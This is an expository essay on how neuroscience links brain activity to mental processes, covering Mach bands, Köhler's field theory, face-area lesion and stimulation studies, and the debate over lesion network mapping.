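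Brindley divided experiments on sensation accordingly. In **Class A** experiments, people only have to show whether they can tell two stimuli apart. **Class B** covers all other reports, such as how bright a light looks or how two different colours are alike. Morgan and colleagues class all illusions as Class B. They cite John Mollon's suggestion that a task is Class A if you can train a pigeon to do it. A pigeon can learn to peck the longer of two lines. If it then pecks one of two equal lines that look unequal to people because of their arrowheads, it may just be choosing the larger outline.

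Teller thought that Brindley's standard excluded too much of what vision scientists actually do. She sorted their linking propositions into five families.

| Family | Claim | Example of its use |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Identical neural states produce identical sensations | Lights that affect all the cones equally look the same |
| Similarity | Similar neural states produce similar sensations | Light from both ends of the spectrum looks reddish, so the two may have similar codes |
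| Mutual exclusivity | Neural states that exclude each other produce sensations that never occur together | Nobody ordinarily sees a reddish green |
| Simplicity | Simple neural states produce simple sensations | A pure yellow appears when the red–green signal is at zero |
| Analogy | Neural activity that looks like a sensation explains it | Bright and dark bands at the edges of a shadow |

Only the claim about identity is close to an axiom. Several of the examples also reverse a claim by reasoning from the sensation to the neural state, and the reverse of a true claim can be false.

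To use the similarity claim, a researcher compares neural states with each other and sensations with each other. Analogy, unlike the other families, requires comparing a neural state with a sensation, usually by graphing both and checking whether the curves have the same shape. The researcher then concludes that one causes the other, but similar curves are not evidence that either influences the other, let alone in which direction.

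### Bright bands and the cells that match them

When a surface changes gradually from dark to light, people see a thin dark band where the change begins and a thin bright band where it ends. A light meter finds neither. The usual textbook explanation of these Mach bands, named after the physicist Ernst Mach, begins with cells in the retina that respond to light at one point and are inhibited by light on either side. Suppose each cell's response is

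rᵢ = Iᵢ − ¼(Iᵢ₋₁ + Iᵢ₊₁)

where Iᵢ is the light at the cell's own position and the other two terms are the light at the neighbouring positions. A row of eight cells would then respond like this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Response | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 10 | 15 | 22.5 | 20 | 20 |

The response dips at position 3 and peaks at position 6, where people see the bands. Some researchers have found similar dips and peaks in the firing of cats' retinal ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve.

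Teller thought this analogy was too ad hoc to explain much as it stood, because nobody had tried to extend it beyond one illusion. If firing in these cells determines how bright things look, it should do so for isolated spots of light and striped patterns as well as for Mach bands, and the peaks in firing should disappear whenever people stop seeing the bands.

She also questioned how researchers had obtained the matching curve. They usually recorded one cell, moved the pattern across it in steps, and assumed that a row of cells would respond the same way to a stationary pattern. That assumption requires the cells to be very alike. In the invented example, the peak is only an eighth higher than the responses beside it, so ordinary differences between cells could hide it.

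Her most general objection was that the retina is far from the end of visual processing. Teller and her colleague Edward Pugh used the term **bridge locus** for the neurons, wherever they are, whose activity is the immediate basis of what a person sees. A retinal explanation works only if the pattern, or something equivalent, survives every stage between the retina and the bridge locus. Teller called this the "nothing mucks it up" proviso. Without an account of those stages, the explanation seems to require a little man in the head who looks at the ganglion cells and sees the bands there.

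What people report seeing, the other half of the comparison, can be unreliable too. Morgan and colleagues describe an experiment in which volunteers judged whether the middle one of three blobs was above or below the line between the other two. When they followed an instruction to answer "up" if unsure, their results shifted as if the blob looked higher, and their judgments were just as precise. A small change in reported appearance can therefore come from how people choose their answers rather than from what they see. This can't explain an illusion as obvious as Mach bands, but it could easily improve or spoil the match between two curves.

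### Does a cell stand for whatever makes it fire most?

In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that many cells in the visual cortex of cats fire fastest when a bar of light has a particular tilt. Textbooks soon called them line detectors and described them as playing a part in seeing lines. The resemblance is appealing because drawings consist of lines and these cells respond to lines.

Teller compared these cells with the cones. One kind of cone responds most to light with a wavelength of about 570 nanometres, but no one calls it a 570-nanometre detector. A bright light of another wavelength can produce the same response, so the cone's output alone doesn't indicate which light was present. Stimuli that produce the same output from a cell form what she called an equivalence class. Peter Lennie and Anthony Movshon found such classes in the cat's visual cortex, where striped patterns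 that differed in spacing, tilt and contrast produced identical responses. A moderate response from a "line detector" could come from a faint line at the tilt that excites the cell most or a strong line at another tilt. To tell these apart, the brain has to compare the responses of many cells, as it compares those of cones to see colour.

The two textbook explanations also contradict each other. In the explanation of Mach bands, every firing rate is meaningful and faster firing signals brighter light, while in the explanation of lines, a cell signals only the stimulus that excites it most. The standard theory of colour adds a third rule, in which a channel's zero signal is part of the code for pure yellow. Teller concluded that a proposed link must make sense as a way for neurons to carry information and be consistent with the other links scientists rely on.

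Teller thought researchers could test specific claims, such as that people see X whenever certain neurons are in a certain state. They would collect the most varied possible set of stimuli that look like X, and an equally varied set that don't, then check how the neurons respond to each. A claim that passed would be a well-established analogy that covered many cases, but she still didn't think that passing would settle how much it explained.

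### Köhler's electrical fields

Wolfgang Köhler, one of the founders of Gestalt psychology, based a theory of perception on resemblance. He held that the brain process behind an experience has the same structure as the experience, a principle he called isomorphism. In his theory, relations such as being enclosed by something or lying between two things must have counterparts in the brain, though seeing a circle needn't produce a circular patch of activity.

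He found a candidate in electricity. According to Köhler, when a person sees a shape, the voltage in the part of the visual cortex that receives the shape differs from the voltage around it, and current flows through the tissue between them. In its simplest form,

J = −σ∇V

where J is the flow of current, σ is how well the tissue conducts, and ∇V is how steeply the voltage changes from place to place. The current at each point depends on the voltages everywhere else. This appealed to Köhler because how one part of a figure looks often depends on the rest of it.

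Köhler's theory could be tested. He supposed that a current raises the resistance of the tissue it passes through, diverting later currents. A person who stares at one figure for a while should then see the next figure shifted away from where the first one was, and in 1944 he and Hans Wallach described many effects of this kind. A few years later, he and Richard Held recorded slow voltage changes from people's scalps as objects moved across their view.

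In *Horizontal Intracortical Organization in the Cerebral Control of Limb Movement*, Sperry described an assumption, common at the time, that "field forces" spreading sideways across the cortex help to integrate its activity. He made many vertical cuts in the part of monkeys' cortex that controls their limbs. The cuts should have disrupted any such spread, but the monkeys' movements remained well coordinated.

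Karl Lashley, Kao Liang Chow and Josephine Semmes tested Köhler's theory of vision in 1951. Gold conducts electricity about a hundred million times better than brain tissue does, so under the theory, gold in the visual cortex should short-circuit the currents around it and distort what the animal sees. They laid strips of gold foil on the visual cortex of one monkey and pushed gold pins into that of another. Both monkeys could still tell apart the visual patterns they had learned to distinguish before the operation.

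The earlier result came from only two monkeys, but Sperry and his colleagues soon got similar results with cats. They trained the cats to pick out a triangle from very similar shapes. In one experiment they made criss-cross cuts in the visual cortex or filled it with short pieces of tantalum wire, a conductor. In another they inserted plates of mica, an insulator, which currents would have to go around. The cats could still make fine distinctions between shapes afterward.

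Köhler replied that voltages build up on the surface of metal in living tissue and oppose the current, so the gold might have short-circuited very little. He also said the cats' brains were so damaged that any theory would predict poor vision, so perhaps the cats had solved the task without really seeing the shapes. Karl Pribram disturbed the electrical activity of monkeys' visual cortex with a chemical paste and found that they could still distinguish patterns. He recalled Köhler saying that this result ruined every current theory of perception, not just Köhler's.

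The point about metal is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to mica. The point about damage is less convincing. If separate fibres carry the signals, an animal can lose many cells and still see fairly well, but if vision depends on the shape of a current through the whole area, dozens of obstacles should alter everything the animal sees. Later experiments showed that weak electrical fields can change when neurons fire, so fields may have some influence, but Köhler's theory required them to do far more.

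His theory predicted what would happen if someone altered the fields. Tests of that prediction largely refuted the theory, which the likeness between fields and shapes could not have done.

### Do codes for touch and sight lead to codes for thought?

Uttal accepted that neuroscientists had found good codes for sensation and movement. When pressure on the skin increases, for example, some nerve fibres fire faster, and researchers can plot firing rate against pressure. But he denied that this success was a reason to expect similar codes for decisions or emotions. Researchers can measure pressure in physical units and trace a short, fairly well understood pathway from the skin to the cortex, but they have no such units or pathway for regret.

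The lack of units is a serious problem for any argument from resemblance. Suppose volunteers rate four experiences as 1, 2, 3 and 4 for sadness, and a brain region's activity in the four cases is 5, 6, 20 and 80. If the ratings only put the experiences in order, any other increasing numbers would be equally good labels. Using 5, 6, 20 and 80 would make the two curves match perfectly, so the data show only that both quantities increased.

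The body's responses to emotion are also hard to interpret. *Toward an Understanding of the Psychological Meaning of Physiological Synchrony* points out that a faster heartbeat can reflect threat, joy, mental effort or temperature regulation, while anxiety can affect the heart, the skin or the breathing. A heart rate that tracks someone's anxiety could therefore also track their mental effort.

But Uttal's two conditions are stricter than they need to be. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky described **place cells**, which are cells in the rat's hippocampus that fire when the animal is in a particular place. The rat has no sense organ for location, and many stages of processing separate these cells from its eyes and nose. Researchers can still work out where a rat is, often to within several centimetres, from the firing of a few dozen place cells, so a code can be precise without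 a simple pathway. This example doesn't refute Uttal's argument about units, though, because location has a physical unit.

Research on decisions gets closer to a purely mental quantity. In a common experiment, a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots and looks left or right to report which way most of them are going. One theory is that the brain adds up noisy evidence until it reaches a limit:

dx = v dt + noise

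Here x is the evidence so far, v is its average strength, and the monkey answers when x reaches A for one choice or −A for the other. If x is in units of the noise that builds up in one second, then

- chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e⁻²ᵛᴬ)
- average decision time in seconds = (A / v) × tanh(vA)

With A = 0.8 and v = 1, the monkey should be right 83% of the time and take about 0.53 seconds to decide. If the dots move together more consistently and v doubles, it should be right 96% of the time and take about 0.37 seconds. The same theory has to fit both accuracy and speed, which is much harder than matching one rising curve to another.

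In 2002 Jamie Roitman and Michael Shadlen found neurons whose firing resembled x in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), part of the parietal lobe. Their firing climbed faster when the motion was stronger, and reached about the same level just before the monkey looked towards the target a given neuron favoured.

Uttal could answer that the dots still provide a physical scale, but choices between drinks don't provide one. If a monkey is as willing to take one drop of grape juice as three drops of water, a drop of juice is worth three of water to that monkey, whatever the juice's sugar content. This unit of value comes from the animal's behaviour. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad found neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, whose firing varied with values measured in this way.

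*Neural Decoding and "Inner" Psychophysics* makes a more general case for this approach, which goes back to 1860, when Gustav Fechner hoped for an exact theory relating mental quantities to the brain. It proposes applying a psychological model to neural activity and predicting behaviour from the result. For instance, a decoder might separate the brain's responses to animals from those to objects. People should then classify a picture quickly if the brain's response to it lies far from the boundary between the two groups, and slowly if it lies close. A correct prediction would link the measured distance to behaviour, which is more than a resemblance, but the activity could still be a by-product of the process that sets the speed.

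Uttal was therefore wrong to set the limit at the senses. He has a better case with emotions such as regret, because no agreed task sets a scale for them as well as trading drinks does.

### When the words don't fit the brain

An analogy also needs a clearly defined mental process. Uttal thought words like "attention" were too vague for this. Even when psychologists have defined a word well, the brain may not divide its work into the same categories. Researchers call an organised list of the kinds of mental process a **cognitive ontology**, and they disagree about whether the current one matches how the brain is organised.

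De Brigard and Gessell write in *The mirage of big-data phrenology* that the evidence increasingly associates each psychological function with many brain regions and each region with many functions. Their example is the hippocampus, which researchers have associated with remembering events, detecting novelty, navigating, constructing scenes, imagining the future and thinking about how the past could have gone differently. Whether researchers saw the hippocampus as a memory organ or a map would therefore depend on whether they began by studying memory or rats in mazes.

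*Meeting the brain on its own terms* explains that perception seems to involve comparing present stimuli with past ones, but the changes in neurons that make this possible are also involved in learning and memory. Observing these changes therefore can't show which of the three is occurring. Conversely, different neural processes may all count as an intention, depending on how a researcher analyzes the concept of intention.

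One explanation is **neural reuse**, which the cognitive scientist Michael Anderson has developed in detail. New circuits rarely evolve from scratch, so newer abilities tend to combine older circuits that keep their earlier uses. Anderson predicted that a recent ability such as language would therefore draw on more widely scattered areas than an older one such as vision, and found that it did in a large collection of imaging studies. On this view, a region used in language is not specifically for language, just as the letter *e* is not specifically for the word *tree*.

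In 2018, Sarah Genon and colleagues proposed that researchers start from a brain region instead of a mental category. They would collect every study in which the region was active, identify the tasks that activate it at more than its usual rate, and look for a single operation that all those tasks require. For example, an operation that ties things to their surroundings might be useful for remembering a party, finding the way home and imagining a holiday.

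De Brigard and Gessell doubt that large databases can deliver this, and recommend working in both directions, piece by piece, while clearing up basic conceptual confusions. These databases, including Neurosynth, label experiments with the same coarse terms that researchers want to replace, which is one reason for caution. Older evidence is also weaker than it looks. According to De Brigard and Gessell, the claim that the patient H.M. kept his working memory after surgery on his hippocampus came from a single test of repeating digits.

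The mind and brain may still have an orderly relationship. Each letter appears in many words and most words need several letters, but the combination of letters still identifies the word. A pattern of activity across many regions might identify a mental process in the same way. But the lack of a one-to-one match does weaken analogies between one process and one region, since the region may resemble the process only because researchers happened to be studying that process.

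### What an analogy is good for

Resemblances have suggested some of the best hypotheses in vision science. In the nineteenth century Ewald Hering noticed that people never see a reddish green or a yellowish blue, and proposed that the visual system codes each pair as opposites. This was a Class B argument of the kind Brindley distrusted. In the 1960s Russell De Valois and others found cells in monkeys that some colours excite and others inhibit, much as Hering's idea suggested. Teller notes that by 1970 Brindley had softened, writing that if Hering proved right, it would help scientists decide whether to pay attention to such arguments. But the colours that best separate these cells are not pure red, green, yellow and blue, so the cells can't by themselves explain why those four look special. The analogy gave researchers something to look for, and the mismatch showed that later stages of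 visual processing must also be involved.

Teller's example of a strong analogy is night vision. A graph of people's sensitivity to each wavelength in dim light has nearly the same shape as a graph of light absorption by rhodopsin, the pigment in the eye's rods. The two match only after a correction for light absorbed by the lens and other parts of the eye before it reaches the rods. That correction implies that someone without a lens should see short wavelengths much better, and in the 1940s George Wald found that people whose lenses had been removed because of cataracts could see ultraviolet light that is almost invisible to everyone else. The similarity between the curves alone gives no reason to expect this result, but it follows if the pigment's absorption of light limits what people can see.

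The neurons in LIP have done less well on a similar test. Their firing, averaged over many trials, climbs smoothly like the evidence in the model, but the average would also climb smoothly if the firing on each trial jumped suddenly at a different moment. In 2015, Kenneth Latimer and colleagues argued that such jumps described many of the neurons better than a gradual climb did. Recordings from many LIP neurons at once have since shown activity on single trials that drifts as the model predicts.

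That makes the resemblance closer, but it doesn't show that the monkey uses the activity to decide. In 2016 Leor Katz and colleagues temporarily silenced LIP with a drug and found almost no effect on the monkeys' choices, while silencing an area that responds to the motion made their choices much worse. Later work suggests that monkeys can quickly compensate for the loss of LIP, so its role is still disputed.

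## What do brain damage and brain stimulation establish?

Katz's team silenced LIP to test whether monkeys use the activity that other researchers had only recorded there. Damaging or silencing a part tests whether it is a necessary component, and activating it tests whether it is a sufficient one. Neither result makes a theory necessary, because an intervention can change behaviour without showing what explains it.

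Medical writers often apply the same two words to the damage instead of the tissue, which reverses them. Joutsa, Lipsman and colleagues (2023), in *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy*, write that if a lesion (an area of damage) in structure X impairs process Y, the lesion is sufficient to cause the impairment but may not be necessary for it. If X means "the structure is intact" and Y means "the process works", the two claims about damage translate like this:

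- **The damage is sufficient for the impairment:** not X → not Y. This is equivalent to Y → X, so the structure is necessary for the process.
- **The damage is necessary for the impairment:** not Y → not X. This is equivalent to X → Y, so the process works whenever the structure is intact.

In *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses*, Seghier and Price (2023) explain that damage to a brain structure is sufficient for an impairment only if every patient with that damage has the impairment. The damage is necessary only if every patient with the impairment has it. One clear exception refutes either claim, but a few confirming cases don't prove it. Because patients recover and brains differ, Seghier and Price prefer to ask whether the damage makes the impairment more probable.

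### A region that responds to faces

In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues scanned 15 people as they looked at photographs of faces and everyday objects. In 12 of them, part of the fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the temporal lobe, responded more strongly to faces. In smaller groups it also responded more to faces than to houses or hands. The team named this region the fusiform face area. The scans showed that faces affect the region, but its activity could have been a by-product of recognition elsewhere in the brain.

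Some people lose the ability to recognise faces after brain damage, a condition called prosopagnosia or face blindness. They may see well enough to describe a nose or a hairstyle but not know their own spouse until he or she speaks. In 2019 the neurologist Alexander Cohen and colleagues collected 44 published cases and mapped the damage. The damage overlapped the face area on the right side of the brain in 29 cases but not in the other 15, so damage to that area is not necessary for face blindness.

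A patient known as P.S. could not recognise faces after a head injury damaged her right occipital lobe and left fusiform gyrus. When Bruno Rossion and colleagues scanned her in 2003, her right face area still responded more to faces than to objects. An intact face area that looks normal on a standard scan is therefore not enough for a person to recognise faces.

The 44 cases can't show whether damage to the area is sufficient for face blindness. Cohen's team searched for people with face blindness, so their collection would not have included anyone who had a damaged face area but still recognised faces. Strokes also rarely stay within one region. The same artery supplies the face area and nearby areas involved in colour vision, and many face-blind patients have lost some colour vision. Seghier and Price distinguish the critical part of a lesion, which causes the symptom, from incidental parts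 that are often damaged at the same time. Incidental damage can correlate with a symptom as strongly as critical damage does.

Electrical stimulation is more precise than brain damage. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find out where seizures begin, and some patients volunteer for experiments while the electrodes are in place. In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues worked with one man who had two electrodes, a centimetre apart, over face-selective patches of his right fusiform gyrus. When they passed current between the electrodes, he said that the faces of people in the room seemed to metamorphose, but objects looked the same. Faces did not change during sham stimulation, with no current, or when current passed through a nearby pair of electrodes over tissue that was not face-selective. During real stimulation he could still name famous people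 in photographs.

That was one patient, but later studies produced similar effects. In 2014 Vinitha Rangarajan, Parvizi and colleagues tested ten patients, five with electrodes on the left and five on the right. Both sides had sites that responded selectively to faces, but only stimulation on the right changed how faces looked. Stimulation on the left caused other visual effects, such as flashes of light. *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* describes tests at 52 fusiform sites, 24 of them face-selective. Patients reported distorted faces only with real current, and only at some of the face-selective sites. The researchers called these reports anecdotal because bedside conditions didn't allow the usual experimental controls. A site's selective response to faces is therefore a useful but unreliable guide to whether stimulating it will change face perception.

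When a patient sees a face as distorted, that is evidence that the region affects perception. In 2017, Gerwin Schalk and colleagues found evidence that it can also produce a perception. They stimulated face-selective sites in a patient who was looking at objects such as a box, and he saw facial features on them. He was awake and the rest of his visual system was working, so the result doesn't show that the region is sufficient by itself.

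### What does the part do?

If the chain on a dirt bike snaps, the rear wheel stops, but this doesn't show that the chain generates the force. Bassett and Bertolero (2019), in *On the nature of explanations offered by network science*, use this example to separate necessity, causation and mechanism, which they think neuroscientists often confuse. The chain is necessary for the wheel to turn, but the mechanism is the whole arrangement, in which the engine produces force and the chain carries it to the wheel.

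Bassett and Bertolero's main example from the brain is the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of nerve fibres that links two areas involved in language. People with damage to it have trouble learning new words, and people with a more robust bundle tend to learn language better. They write that these findings together are consistent with the theory that the bundle transmits information during word learning, but don't prove it. They add that with only the evidence from damage, we would know that word learning needs the bundle but would have no mechanism to explain why.

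They separate necessity from causation a little too sharply. Snapping the chain causes the wheel to stop, and on Woodward's account of causation that is enough to make the chain a cause of the wheel's motion. But the test doesn't show what the chain does to move the wheel. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) have better terms for this in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, where they say an intervention can establish a part's causal relevance without identifying its causal role.

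Bassett and Bertolero recommend adding correlations, such as the one between the speed of the chain and the speed of the wheel. But that correlation doesn't show whether the chain generates the force or only passes it on, because the speeds would match either way. It is more useful to watch the other parts after the chain breaks. If the front sprocket keeps spinning, the force must come from the engine's side of the chain. Bassett and Bertolero similarly say that researchers need to measure the whole system.

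Researchers disagree in the same way about what the fusiform face area does. Kanwisher thinks it is specialised for faces. Isabel Gauthier has argued that it distinguishes between similar members of any category a person knows well. In 2000, she and her colleagues found that it responded more strongly to birds in bird experts and to cars in car experts. Both theories predict that damage will impair face recognition and that electrical stimulation will distort how faces look. Parvizi's patient saw objects normally during stimulation, which fits Kanwisher's theory and also fits Gauthier's unless he was an expert on those objects. Even if the region processes only faces, it might measure the spacing of the features, compare each face with an average one, or do something nobody has proposed.

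### When silencing and damage disagree

Male zebra finches learn a courtship song when young and sing it with little variation for the rest of their lives. In 2015, Timothy Otchy and colleagues tested a small brain region called Nif, which sends signals to HVC, a region that controls song. Silencing Nif suddenly with a drug severely disrupted the birds' singing. Destroying Nif permanently also made their singing worse at first, but the song recovered within days. The recovery shows that the birds can sing without Nif, even though the drug result suggests that they need it.

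Recordings from HVC explained the difference. Losing its usual input from Nif disturbed HVC's activity, and the song returned as that activity went back to normal. Suddenly removing an input can therefore disrupt a behaviour that doesn't require it. Sudden silencing gives the brain no time to reorganise, which is why it is supposed to be the cleaner test, but it also gives downstream regions no time to adjust.

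However, recovery doesn't prove that a part was doing nothing, because another part may have taken over its job, as monkeys' quick compensation for losing LIP suggests. Seghier and Price ask whether a region still counts as necessary if the symptoms last only until other circuits adapt. The best answer is probably to specify when the region was necessary. For example, Nif was necessary for normal song in the minutes after silencing, but not a few weeks later.

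Silencing two parts of the brain together can reveal what silencing each separately would miss. In 2016 Nuo Li and colleagues trained mice to feel the position of a pole with their whiskers, wait briefly, and then lick to the left or right. During the wait, neurons in a motor area on both sides of the brain fire in a pattern that predicts the coming lick. Hu and colleagues describe three possible explanations. Each side might maintain its pattern through its own circuits alone, the two sides might hold partly redundant copies, or each side might depend on the other.

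The team used light to silence one side briefly. This disrupted the side's pattern, which recovered quickly once the light went off. When they silenced both sides, the pattern had not recovered by the end of the wait. This suggests that an undisturbed side can restore the other. After the team cut the fibres between the sides, each could hold the plan by itself. Together, these results fit only a system whose two sides are linked and partly redundant. The experiments ruled out two serious theories of how the system is organised, but they don't show how either side represents "lick left".

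The two halves of the mouse's motor area are near copies of each other, but in degeneracy, the parts that can produce the same function may be quite different. Suppose some people subtract using region X, others use region Y, and a third group can use either.

| Damage | People who rely on X | People who rely on Y | People who can use either |
|---|---|---|---|
| X only | Can't subtract | Can subtract | Can subtract |
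| Y only | Can subtract | Can't subtract | Can subtract |
| X and Y | Can't subtract | Can't subtract | Can't subtract |

If people rely on different brain regions for the same task, evidence from a single patient can mislead. A neurologist whose patient can't subtract after damage to region X may conclude that everyone needs X, while another whose patient subtracts normally after the same damage may conclude that X plays no role in subtraction. Large studies don't necessarily fix this. If 50 patients out of 100 rely on X, 30 rely on Y and 20 can use either, damage to X impairs only half of them, and researchers who expect one answer for everybody may treat the other half's results as noise.

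The neurobiologist Paul Grobstein concluded from problems like these that lesions can prove a circuit is adequate to support a behaviour, but not that it is necessary. If an animal still performs a task after losing part of its brain, whatever remains must be adequate for the task. Seghier and Price think he was right about functions that recover or that vary between people, but that lesions can sometimes establish necessity when their effects are stable over time and the same in everyone.

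### Opposite losses in different patients

Some face-blind patients recognise objects fairly well. If telling faces apart is harder than telling a cup from a shoe, mild damage to a single recognition system could impair face recognition but spare object recognition. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the brain handles faces separately.

That explanation predicts that nobody will have the opposite problem. But in 1997 Morris Moscovitch and colleagues described C.K., a man who had great difficulty recognising objects and reading after a head injury but recognised upright faces normally. A **double dissociation** is a pair of results like this, in which one patient fails at task A but not task B and another fails at B but not A. It is strong evidence against any theory in which both tasks draw on a single resource and one needs more of it.

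Magnetic stimulation can produce similar patterns in healthy people. In 2009 David Pitcher and colleagues stimulated three neighbouring areas at the back right of the brain. Stimulating one area made people worse at telling faces apart, stimulating another made them worse at telling objects apart, and stimulating the third made them worse at telling bodies apart. Testing healthy people avoids some problems with studying patients, whose brains may have reorganised since the injury.

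But a double dissociation doesn't prove that the brain has a separate part for each task. If one camera's focus ring jams at the near end and another's jams at the far end, the first will take sharp pictures of flowers and blurred pictures of mountains, and the second will do the reverse, even though each camera uses a single ring to focus on both. A single adjustable process in the brain could also fail in opposite ways. Researchers have produced double dissociations by damaging artificial networks that had no separate part for each task.

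Opposite patterns can also arise by chance if researchers search through enough patients. Suppose 200 people take tests of face and object recognition, and the gap between each person's two scores reflects only measurement error. With a cutoff that catches the most extreme 2.5% at each end, about five people will seem to have a special problem with faces and five with objects. Retesting would expose most of these cases, but it would not show whether face and object recognition are the right abilities to distinguish. C.K., for example, had trouble with upside-down faces, so he may have kept the ability to process upright faces as wholes rather than every ability involved in recognizing faces.

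### How far stimulation spreads

In transcranial magnetic stimulation, a strong current lasting about a thousandth of a second passes through a coil held against the head. Its magnetic field induces a current in the cortex below. Bestmann and Feredoes (2013), in *The Year in Cognitive Neuroscience*, report that the resulting activity reaches neighbouring regions within tens of milliseconds and then quickly spreads to more distant ones. The magnetic pulses over the angular gyrus that disrupted new sums could therefore have acted partly through connected regions.

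The spread also depends on what the person is doing. In one experiment that Bestmann and Feredoes describe, pulses over the left premotor cortex reduced activity in motor areas on the other side of the brain when volunteers rested, but increased it when they gripped something. In another, volunteers had to remember faces while ignoring pictures of houses, or the reverse. Pulses over the right frontal lobe increased activity in the fusiform face area when volunteers had to remember faces, and in an area that responds to places when they had to remember houses. The pulses had no such effect when there were no distracting pictures.

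The second experiment used this spread to compare two theories, in which the frontal lobe protects memory from distraction either by strengthening what the person wants to remember or by suppressing the distraction. The pulses increased activity only in the area that processes the remembered pictures, which favoured the first theory. Researchers could see this only because they were scanning the brain during stimulation.

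Implanted electrodes act on a smaller patch of tissue, but their effects also spread. *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation* describes one patient with electrodes in several face-selective regions. Stimulating any of four regions weakened face-selective activity in distant regions, including some on the opposite side of the brain. The effects spread both from front to back and from back to front. So when current in the fusiform gyrus distorts how a patient sees a face, the cause may be disrupted activity elsewhere in the network.

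Stimulation that produces no response is also hard to interpret. *A framework for focal and connectomic mapping of transiently disrupted brain function* (Elmalem, Moody and colleagues, 2023) analysed 477 stimulation sites on the inner surface of the frontal lobes in 37 patients. About half of the stimulations produced no response. The study counted only movements, interrupted movements, sensations and speech disturbances as responses, so a site with no response could still be important for a function that nobody tested.

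### Mapping damage onto networks

The 15 face-blind patients whose damage missed the right face area may still have something in common with the other 29, and **lesion network mapping** is a way to look for it. Researchers mark each patient's lesion on a standard brain, then use scans of about a thousand healthy people at rest to measure how strongly signals from that location correlate with signals from the rest of the brain. They combine the maps for all the lesions and look for places connected to most of them. Cohen's team found that all 44 lesion locations were functionally connected to the right fusiform face area.

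The method has produced some impressive matches. Joutsa and colleagues, who include Michael Fox, one of its developers, cite eleven lesions that happened to relieve patients' tremors. The lesions were in different places, but all were connected to a part of the thalamus that surgeons already target to treat tremor. However, the lesions are accidental interventions, while the connections are correlations from other people's brains, so names some researchers use for the method, such as "causal brain mapping", apply better to the lesions than to the network.

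In January 2026 van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues, in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, argued that the method has a mathematical flaw. In a simplified form, the final map is

map = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

where cᵢ lists the correlations between the location of lesion i and every place in the brain. All these lists come from the same table of healthy brain activity, and some places correlate with much of the brain, so they score highly on many of the lists. Suppose each list consists of a shared pattern plus an independent part peculiar to the lesion's location. Averaging the lists for 25 scattered lesions preserves the shared pattern but shrinks the rest to about a fifth of its usual size. The map then mostly shows which places are well connected in healthy people, whatever was wrong with the patients.

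Van den Heuvel and colleagues reanalysed 102 published maps and found a statistically significant trace of this general pattern in 78. The maps for post-traumatic stress disorder and for cognitive decline in Parkinson's disease correlated at 0.73. For several conditions, placing the lesions at random produced maps much like the originals. But the average correlation between published maps was only 0.40, so the maps were not nearly identical overall.

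Fox and his colleague Shan Siddiqi replied that their own studies already deal with the overlap by comparing each condition with lesions that cause other symptoms. Van den Heuvel doubts that further tests can solve the problem as long as every map comes from a single table of connections, according to *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Askham, 2026). František Váša, a neuroscientist on neither team, thought the truth lay somewhere in between, because the critique had not ruled out that the maps contain some information about particular conditions.

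The May preprint *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) supports that middle view. It compared real maps with 10,000 maps made by moving the lesions to random places while keeping their size, shape and overlap. Maps for visual deficits (40 lesions), amnesia (43) and stuttering (20) contained regions that chance placement didn't explain. The map for migraine contained none, although with only 11 lesions the test may have been too weak to find any. Van den Heuvel's team had run a similar check with random lesions, and 70 of the 78 maps they could test failed it. The method can probably find real networks, but many published ones need rechecking.

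The two sides also disagree about what would count as success. A 2020 study found that the method couldn't predict people's deficits after a stroke, and Cohen, Ferguson and Fox (2021), in *Lesion network mapping predicts post-stroke behavioural deficits and improves localization*, replied that it could. In The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*, Fox said that the most important test is whether a map helps patients, which several clinical trials are now examining. A successful trial would be a good reason to use the treatment, but it wouldn't show that the map was specific to the disorder, because stimulating a well-connected brain region might help with many disorders.

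The map of face blindness doesn't show the most obvious sign of the problem, since the fusiform face area doesn't keep appearing in maps of unrelated conditions. Cohen's team also compared their cases with lesions that caused other symptoms. But 29 of the 44 face-blindness lesions overlapped the face area, so a connection to it was almost guaranteed, and the finding depends mainly on the other 15. It also depends on how strong a correlation has to be to count as a connection. Cohen and Fox (2020), in *Reply*, acknowledged that this cutoff was still up to the researcher. With one common cutoff, van den Heuvel and colleagues found that the average artificial lesion was "connected" to 64% of the brain.

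A more direct check for any one patient is to scan that person's own face area. In healthy people, this area responds more to a series of different faces than to one face repeated, which shows that it is sensitive to whose face it is. In 2006 Christine Schiltz, Rossion and colleagues found that P.S.'s right face area didn't show this difference, although it still responded more to faces than to objects. This counts against any theory in which the right face area can tell people apart without help from the regions she had lost to her injury.

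## What can converging evidence from several sciences rule out?

Neither P.S.'s scan nor her injury alone would have counted against that theory. Hubbard's defence of imaging relied on combining methods with different weaknesses in this way. The slow response of blood vessels can distort a scan, but it can't stop a patient from recognising her husband. A stroke that destroys two neighbouring regions can mislead a neurologist, but it doesn't affect a healthy volunteer's scan. So if two methods with unrelated faults agree, either the claim is true or two unlikely errors have occurred together.

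### How much a second method adds

Suppose researchers use a scan and a magnetic stimulation test to find out whether a parietal region does the borrowing in subtraction. Each method has an 80% chance of a positive result if the region does the borrowing and a 20% chance if it doesn't. A positive result therefore has a Bayes factor, or **likelihood ratio**, of 4. If the two methods' errors are independent, the ratios multiply:

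odds after both results = odds before × 4 × 4

Someone who starts out undecided should believe the claim with 80% confidence after one positive result and 94% after two.

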